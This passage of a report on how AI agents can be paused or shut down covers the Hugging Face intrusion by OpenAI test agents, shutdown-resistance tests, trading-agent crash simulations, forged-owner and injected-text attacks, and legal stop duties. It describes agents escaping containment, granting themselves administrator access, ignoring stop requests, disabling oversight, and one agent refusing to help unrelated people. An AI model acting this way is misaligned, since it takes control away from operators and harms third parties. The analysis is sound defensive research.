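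In a common process-plant design that Perez describes, a loss of power or signal moves the plant to its safe state, so a broken wire causes a shutdown. Inactivity also ends a permission at Lido, where a committee loses its power to pause if it doesn't send a heartbeat signal each year.

Choosing *L* involves the usual trade-off between false stops and missed ones. An agent that takes two actions a second could take another 1,200 before a ten-minute limit expires. A one-minute limit reduces that to 120, but a two-minute fault in the controller would stop every healthy agent that relies on it.

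### Rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It can repair harm that a stop came too late to prevent, but it can also erase good work. Suppose a company copies its database every hour, an agent begins corrupting it at 2:20, and someone notices at 4:50. Restoring the 2:00 copy removes the agent's errors along with almost three hours of everyone else's work. If the program has logged each record the agent changed, the company can restore only those records, but people may already have relied on the wrong values.

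An operator can't undo a sent email or a published password, and can only send a correction or replace the password. Saved copies have to be out of the agent's reach. The operator should also remove the agent's access before restoring anything, because otherwise the agent may repeat what it did.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Yue knew from the start which agent to stop and where it was running, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to stop agents without knowing whose they were. The agents came from an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round both restrictions and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Perez, citing an independent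 investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws that the agents had used, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face took these steps as an outside service that the agents had attacked. When it published its account on July 16, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack, so it could not have asked a provider to cut the model off.

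This ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the agents were still running at OpenAI and went on attacking its internal research systems. On July 19 an alert there led staff to investigate and stop the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The companies identified the source about a week after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21.

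OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Its technical report says an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On June 27 an alert led staff to trace suspicious network activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service on July 4, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. The leaders of the response had repaired the service without addressing the behaviour that crashed it, because they had not understood that the agents were sharing discoveries.

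The final shutdown took ten days. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Meanwhile, agents running on a different model had found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI owned the models, the program and many of the machines, but it did not have a complete list of what was running. By July 23, it believed it had shut down all work involving the main family of models, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version.

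According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. A 30-minute limit would have been useful in this case, since the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, but it would be far too slow to stop a nine-second deletion.

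OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitor after it had studied the incident and knew what to look for.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to see whether anything had stopped the AI system. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies stopped their own systems in 76 cases, for example by withdrawing a product. Government agencies did so in 58 cases, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system stopped it in only 32.

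The 80% figure partly reflects what counts as a stop. Perez does not count withdrawing a product as a stop if the harm is already complete. A fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot therefore falls into the same group as a biased scoring system that courts used for years, even though the crash left only moments to intervene and the scoring system could have been suspended at any time.

A stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, and Perez sorted these cases by whether they lacked the technology to stop the system or the legal or institutional authority to use existing means.

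| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Perez calls systems agentic if they acted over several steps with little supervision. Someone stopped the system in only about 38 of 120 incidents involving agentic systems. Perez's figures imply that a usable stop existed but went unused in another 47, and that there was no usable stop in the remaining 35. Failure to use a stop was thus more common than the lack of one. The technology to stop the system was missing in 30 of those 35 cases, but most of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents.

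In the first round of coding, two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident under the same written rules. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Their agreement on feasibility scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This score tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the raw agreement is also low.

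Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed in advance and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 cases, mostly harder ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

The split between authority and technology is less certain still, because Perez has no agreement figure for it. His rules also counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, even though it isn't technically possible to screen such content reliably. If all 236 informational cases in the authority column moved to the technology column, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to 43%. The pattern for physical harms would not change.

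The database also leaves out most successful stops, because an operator who stops an agent before it does any damage has little to report. The true share of faulty systems that someone stops is therefore probably higher than 20%. The database is better evidence of what goes wrong when harm becomes public than of how well stops work in general.

### Whether models comply with a shutdown

Perez classed only two incidents as resistance to a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it. His data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the evidence on resistance comes from tests.

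In the best-known test, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, thirteen models worked through maths problems and were warned partway through that the computer would soon shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, according to Perez. He contrasts this with a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios, in which the rate of misconduct to avoid shutdown was 15.8%, among the lowest for any motive. The tests count different things, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the choice of scenario clearly matters a lot.

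In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people have concluded too much from such results. The maths test was one study of one task, nothing serious was at stake, and the researchers had told the models to finish the work. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 was the main exception, at 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he does not consider this strong evidence that people could not shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe.

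Clearer instructions evidently help, but their effect is hard to predict. Perez notes that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow it into the system prompt, whose standing instructions are supposed to take priority over a user's message.

A newer test partly addresses the complaint about artificial scenarios. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work, including 50 sessions with real software developers. They gave seven models a way to check that each request carried the operator's digital signature. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to comply no more than 0.3% of the time in any setting. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. In the developers' sessions, four of the seven models complied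 every time. The study did not include the later GPT-6 or Fable 5.2 models.

Without the signature check, failures on the same tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Some of the increase may be reasonable caution, since an agent that obeys any stop message will also obey a stranger's. But in most of the additional failures, the model neither refused nor asked for a delay and went on with the task, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

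The models often mentioned unfinished work in their explanations. When a request said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the magnet effect in share trading, where an approaching limit makes people act sooner. Without the signature check, the budget warning produced more failures than any of the other five stop messages. A program that enforces a spending limit should therefore block further spending rather than rely on a warning to the model.

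Even a low failure rate matters in a large fleet. If an operator sent a stop message to 10,000 agents and 0.3% ignored it, 30 would still be running. The test also recorded only what each model wrote in response, with its commands blocked. It did not measure whether a model would interfere with the stop mechanism beforehand. Perez cites earlier experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it.

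A stop enforced through the program, the credentials or the outside service works even if the model resists, so operators can choose where to put the stop before they know how often models resist. But the agent must not be able to reach those controls. At OpenAI, agents could reach them because they had made themselves administrators of systems that were supposed to contain them. An operator can test for this weakness by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to switch off the stop.

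## Simulated tests of automatic halts for AI trading agents

A stop outside the model also takes effect without waiting for the model to respond, which can take minutes for a trading agent. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several AI agents debate each trade, and found that a decision took more than four minutes even in its fastest configuration. They reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of that code enforced a loss limit outside the model. To find out how much such controls matter, Wang and Saxena measured how language models trade, then put agents that trade the same way into a simulated market.

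### How the models traded

The three models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received short descriptions of a market in which it held 300 shares of one company, and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions covered three companies and nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%. The shares were either just bought or already down 3%, and the descriptions contained either no news or an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model received each of the 108 descriptions (3 × 9 × 2 × 2) three times, so it made 324 decisions.

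DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without any news, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini, also without news, often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if it was losing money.

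Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release that had wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers also tested a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the others it identified the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognised the 2013 hoax, which would not help it detect a new one.

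### One simulated hour

The simulated market trades a single share, worth $100, for one hour. Simulated "value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell in the same way when it is above. If everyone else sells *S* shares a second, the price falls until the value traders are buying just as many, which happens at roughly

*S* / 80 dollars below $100.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins. The fake report about the company's accounts lowers the price by only 0.1% if there are no agents in the market. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by 2.6%. A larger program, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, sells 220,000 shares over five minutes and lowers it by 9.2%.

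The researchers then added as many as 800 agents, which each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The agents followed the choices measured earlier, so most runs needed no new calls to a model. In a check with live calls to Luna, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured choices. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, using the same random price movements with and without each control.

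They tested four controls. A freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three standard deviations of its normal movement within a minute. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, and caps its holding at 300 shares. A news check makes agents ignore a report until a second source confirms it. The last control is Limit Up-Limit Down, the US trading pause for individual stocks.

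The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek.

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

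The headline causes such a large price fall because the agents sell at the same time. About 14 in 15 agents receive the headline, and together they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. The formula gives a fall of about $5.80. The rest of the 9.6% fall probably comes from the agents selling in blocks of 300, since each block moves the price further as the market becomes more volatile. The smaller sell program involves more shares but takes ten minutes, so the value traders can absorb most of them.

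The freeze stops most of these orders before they reach the market. The simulated hour has about 30 minutes left when the freeze ends, so the 1.1% also reflects any renewed selling when the agents restart. In the larger sell program, the freeze removes only the part of the fall that the agents added, because it does not apply to the program itself. How much the agents added depends on the model. Gemini agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

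### Why the exchange pause did not start

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs, which covered 200 and 400 agents on each of the three models. The five-minute average that sets its price band fell along with the price. For example, if the price stays at $100 for one minute and then falls steadily to $92 over the next four, the five-minute average is $96.80. The lower edge of the 5% band is then $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching it. In the simulation, the price may have touched the band at times, but it never stayed there for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause.

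During the larger sell program, the price fell fast enough to start about two pauses per run, which reduced the fall but left it well above 9.2%. The freeze responds to much smaller movements. The model's settings imply that it starts after a fall of roughly 15 to 25 cents within a minute, while the exchange's band begins $5 below the average price. An exchange could hardly stop all trading in a share over a 20-cent fall, but a broker can use a more sensitive trigger because its freeze stops only the agents.

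### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

The loss limit stops an agent from trading and leaves it holding its shares. The researchers also tested a stop-loss order, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss. It caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

Each sale pushed the price down and triggered other agents' orders. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them, and the simulated price falls by at least 0.04 cents for each share sold. Selling them all at once would lower the price by $48 before the value traders could respond, and by more once volatility rose. The 50 shocks without a collapse were probably the runs that combined the smaller sell program with Luna agents, since the price in those runs fell only 2.6% and would not have reached the trigger. The freeze did not help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss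 orders in place, the larger sell program ended in collapse in all 150 runs.

Real investors buy at different prices, so their stop-loss orders would not all trigger so close together, and a real collapse would probably be less extreme. But stop orders set one another off in the same way in the E-mini market in 2010. Outside finance, thousands of agents could similarly overload a backup payment service if they all switched to it when the main one was faulty. An automatic safeguard is safer if it makes an agent do less, particularly when many agents have the same safeguard.

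The loss limit doesn't stop agents from selling before they have lost anything, so the market still crashed by at least 5% in 6% of runs after the fake headline.

### Faster agents and false stops

Faster decisions made the crashes worse. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the larger sell program led to a fall of 35.9%. The agents reacted sooner and sold while the program was still selling. If 400 agents sell everything within one minute instead of four, they sell 2,000 shares a second instead of 500. Fast controls still helped, and with the freeze and the loss limit the fall was again 9.2%.

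The freeze also halted agents when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average, four times as often as it stopped DeepSeek agents. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would be stopped for 24 minutes of that hour. Gemini agents buy after small falls, so their own trading moves the price more. A single sale of 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents, and two in quick succession could start a freeze.

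With the looser threshold of five standard deviations, Gemini's false stops dropped to 1.5 an hour. DeepSeek's dropped proportionally more, from 0.6 to 0.2. The freeze and loss limit together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents, compared with about one point at the stricter setting. The looser threshold therefore looks better in this market. But Gemini still had several times as many false stops as DeepSeek at the same threshold, so an operator who changes models should test the threshold again.

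The researchers also tested whether the controls would trap investors in a share whose true value had fallen. When the true value dropped by 8%, agents without the controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. However, the test covered only one piece of bad news. If more had followed during the freeze, investors would have lost money because their agents could not sell.

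### How far the results carry

The simulated share is so thinly traded that selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. It would take more agents to crash a more heavily traded share. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported by September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and trade as if they were the same model.

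Real agents also vary more than the simulated ones. When the researchers gave each agent its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still did in 97%. Mixing the three models made little difference, with 200 agents causing a crash in 92% of runs. Using different models may protect a market less than expected if they all react to bad news in the same way. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise warns that similar training data may lead trading agents to similar strategies.

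The results for the two sell programs are less certain than those for the headline because they depend on how often a model sells when prices fall. The researchers had only nine answers for each combination of price change, news and holding. When they resampled those answers, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sell program into a crash in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the resample.

A more important gap is that the models had no information about the freeze when they made their choices, so the simulation can't show whether agents would sell early to avoid being locked in, as some human traders seem to do. Repeating the 324 decisions with a warning that trading may soon stop would test this. Budget warnings made some models hurry to finish their work, which is a reason to take the possibility of early selling seriously.

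The freeze also needs a price that shows the harm within a minute, which work outside finance rarely provides. The particular threshold does not apply to most agents, but two findings do: a stop should not wait for the model, and it should not itself trigger more actions.

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, used a language model to set the behaviour of 100 simulated Bitcoin traders and ran the market 500 times. It crashed in 17.6% of runs. They estimated that less "leverage" would lower the rate to 13.6%, but they calculated leverage from how fast the price was moving and accelerating, not from how much the traders had borrowed. The estimate therefore mainly shows that a price already moving fast is more likely to crash. This makes sudden acceleration a plausible trigger for a halt, but it isn't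 evidence that the halt would work.

### Tiered halts and transaction delays

Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. propose similar controls for groups of agents that trade goods, services or information with one another, but neither proposal includes a test.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a tiered system in which a warning sign, such as one group taking over a shared resource, can first lead to higher fees or a limit on how many requests the agents may send. A general pause is the last step, and full operation resumes only after an analysis has identified the problem and, if necessary, someone has contained it.

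Higher fees would probably do little to reduce selling after a fake headline, because an agent that expects a 10% loss will pay a 0.1% fee to avoid it. A limit on requests could work better, since it would spread the selling over a longer time. South Korea's exchange already has a tiered system, but its milder stop did not prevent the full halts of July 2026.

The proposal would also keep details of the monitoring secret so that agents can't exploit them. This might weaken any magnet effect, since traders can't rush to beat a threshold they don't know. But agents could learn the approximate threshold from repeated halts, and the secrecy would make it harder for their operators to plan for a halt or dispute one.

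Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that choose energy suppliers for households, in a report that the Australian government commissioned but did not adopt as policy. If one supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next one. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to slow such cycles and give people time to respond.

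Giving every agent the same delay might only postpone a crash. If 400 trading agents all had to wait ten minutes after the fake headline, their orders would still arrive within four minutes of one another. The delay would help only if someone discovered the hoax and cancelled the orders in time. Delays of different lengths would spread the orders out, much as different decision intervals did in the simulation. In the energy example, a delay could make the swings larger if households acted on prices that had since changed.

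The same report suggests a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final, which works like a timelock. In its example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel. The case for delay is stronger here than in the energy market, because one person can recognise the mistake and has the authority to reverse it.

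Halting a whole group of agents is harder when they use several platforms. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a problem that spreads between platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. A freeze that covers only some of the agents may achieve little. If 800 agents held the simulated share and only half traded through a broker that could freeze their trading, the other 400 would be enough to crash the price.

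## False stops, forged commands and control over the stop

A pause mechanism works just as well for someone who has no right to use it. A stranger may forge the operator's command or provoke a stop by making a harmless agent look dangerous. A government may also stop a model on weak evidence, as critics say the United States did in June 2026.

### A stranger with the owner's name

Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to manipulate AI agents that had email, files and accounts on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, took orders from an owner named Chris. A researcher who was not the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the researcher's permanent Discord ID number had not changed.

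The researcher next opened a private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier refusals, and accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership. It began preparing to shut down when the researcher told it to. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records, and let the researcher reassign administrator access.

The shutdown was the least harmful of these requests, because an owner can restart an agent but may have no copy of its memory. All the requests depended on the same weak check. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash's instructions could have included the owner's ID number, which would have defeated this trick on Discord. An agent that also takes messages from other services would need an equally reliable ID for the owner on each one.

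### Why authentication belongs outside the conversation

A model receives everything as text, including the sender's name and any claim to be the owner. A password in the conversation is only slightly better proof of identity, because the agent might repeat it to someone else or save it in a file that others can read.

A digital signature avoids this problem. The operator uses a secret key to compute a number from the exact wording of a command, and the program that runs the agent checks that number with a matching public key. A signature copied onto a different command fails the check. To keep anyone from reusing an old command, each command can include the agent's name, the time and a serial number that the program accepts only once.

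The program that checks the signature should also carry out the stop, because models sometimes ignored even verifiable stop requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests. Perez argues that the system must also check whether the sender is authorized to give that particular command. Someone on night duty, for example, might be allowed to pause an agent but not to delete its files.

Authentication can also cause a missed stop, for example if the only person with the key is asleep. The operator therefore needs a second route with separate credentials, such as shutting down the machine through the cloud host. Outsiders may notice the harm first, so they should be able to phone someone who can stop the agent, but not stop it themselves.

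### Text that stops any agent that reads it

A website owner can't send a signed command to an unknown agent that is collecting customers' addresses, but does control the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether text on a page could stop such an agent. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or spreading false information, worded to get past the models' safety training. The researchers put a message on the second page each agent opened and recorded whether it stopped on reading the message, stopped later or carried on to the end.

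Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the message, which should not count for or against it. If *R* is the share of agents that refuse on their own and *H* is the share that stop on first reading the message, then the message's success rate is

*H* / (1 − *R*).

For example, if 40% of agents refuse on their own and another 30% stop when they read the message, the message has stopped half of the agents that read it.

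By this measure, the most effective message, which a program found by testing many candidates, stopped 47.1% of agents on average. A handwritten instruction to stop averaged 46.3%, and a legal warning stopped 22.6%. The average across all messages varied greatly between models, at 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for the open model Gemma 4. Real success rates would probably be lower, because the test ensured that every agent that got far enough saw the message. Each result also comes from a single run.

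Such messages could help third parties because they require no cooperation from the agent's operator or provider. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents had broken into its systems. But the messages also disrupt agents doing legitimate work. Lee and colleagues tested the same messages on GPT-5.2 agents given 250 harmless tasks.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents that stopped on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
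|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| Handwritten instruction | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Message found by a program | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| String of optimised characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Suppose 1,000 legitimate agents and ten malicious ones visit a site. At these rates, the message found by a program would stop five of the malicious agents and reduce the number of legitimate agents that finish their tasks from 787 to 220. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by placing messages only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages.

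The same results show how outsiders could disrupt agents on purpose. Many people can put text where an agent will read it, such as in a product review, an email or a shared document. A seller could use the text of a product listing to stop buyers' agents from comparing prices, without breaking into any system. The buyers might think their agents had malfunctioned.

A malicious operator can also tell its agents in advance to ignore such messages. When the researchers did this, the success rate of the handwritten instruction fell from 62.9% to 7.7%, and that of the message found by a program fell from 56.8% to 16.4%. Honest operators have good reason to protect their agents in a similar way, because criminals hijack agents with instructions hidden on web pages. As these protections improve, text on a page will become less useful for stopping malicious agents and for disrupting honest ones.

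Lee and colleagues regard the messages as a stopgap until there is a standard, authenticated way for a site to tell agents what they may do. Such a standard would spare legitimate agents, but a malicious operator could still ignore it, so a site that needs a reliable stop has to refuse the agent's requests on its own server.

### Provoked stops and tired reviewers

An attacker may be able to stop an agent with a complaint or an alarm instead of a forged command. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, dismissed each remedy that Ash offered and pressed for a larger one. Ash removed the names from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server and refused to help people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It kept refusing for more than an hour, until its owner told it that it could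 stay. Although the complaint was justified, it let one person stop the agent from helping everyone else.

A different researcher used Ash to attack other agents. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash tried to do so and also removed people from the server. The attacker in the Tornado Cash case likewise changed the code after voters had approved it. A signature check on commands sent to Ash would not have helped, because the new instructions arrived in a document that Ash already trusted. An agent should therefore be able to stop other agents only if its operator has deliberately given it that power.

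These are individual cases, so they establish that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If each alert takes three minutes to review, an attacker who sets off 200 creates ten hours of work. One concern Reid and colleagues raise is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". An attacker could exploit this by sending the harmful request after the false alarms.

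An attacker who sent fifty harmless commands first might raise a dangerous command's chance of approval from about 83% to 95%, based on the catch rates in Anthropic's test of human reviewers. Nobody was deliberately flooding those reviewers, so a real attack could have a larger or smaller effect. The Citigroup trader stopped checking within a single order, overriding hundreds of warnings without reading them.

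If an operator pauses an agent automatically whenever approval requests suddenly increase, an attacker could stop the agent by causing an increase. It would be safer to block only the source of the requests, such as one customer's messages, and let the agent continue its other work.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order cut off all users' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked risky requests, including many about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

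The order came after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the model's safeguards. Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Concern about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also played a part (Nolan, 2026). On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

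The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

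Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Billing addresses would not have solved the problem, because they don't show whether someone in Chicago is a French or American citizen. A provider can limit a stop to certain users only if it already knows who they are.

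### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. In later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

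Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask.

Officials put much of the blame on Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if the company had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports both a complaint that the chief executive was unavailable and a denial from a source who says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

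Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its own tests. The tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little new help, but not that the safeguards would have stopped a better one. The government's case is harder to assess because, according to Perez, the government published neither the order nor a specific security finding.

### The staged return

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This was probably easier because Mythos 5 had a small number of known users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

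By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the incident still affected users after the models returned. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

### What dependence on one provider means

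Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most operators had something to fall back on. Suddenly losing a model they had relied on for a year would have been much worse.

An operator can prepare by testing a second model and saving each agent's progress in a form another model can use. If the operator wants protection against a provider-wide failure, the second model should come from a different provider. Staff should also know which tasks they can do by hand.

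A backup model can defeat a justified stop. Suppose a provider cuts off an agent because it is attacking another company. If the agent's program automatically switches to another provider's model, the attack continues. Providers could reduce this risk by using different error messages for withdrawing a whole model and for stopping one customer's agent. The program could then switch automatically when a model is withdrawn but wait for a person's approval when the agent is stopped.

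### Legal duties to stop AI systems

Few laws say who may stop an AI system or require anyone to make stopping possible. Perez examined forty laws, standards, company policies and other instruments, and found binding stop requirements in only seven, several of which were not yet in force. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share with binding requirements from 18% to 25%.

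Only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use a system.

| Provision | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A human overseer can interrupt the system | Whenever the overseer decides to intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The operator must suspend use | It has reason to think that use as instructed may pose a risk |
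| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | A central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent danger to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers, providers or state agencies can suspend the system | A serious incident |

The EU AI Act's stop requirement covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14(4)(e) calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state, but the Act does not define a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build the stop, and a different company may supply the underlying model.

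Article 26(5) requires the operator to suspend a system that may pose a risk even when used according to the instructions, and to inform the supplier and the authorities. Perez objects that operators have to judge the risk themselves, often with little information beyond what the supplier gives them. No public authority can use the stop button. National authorities can order a supplier to correct or withdraw a risky system, but may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it.

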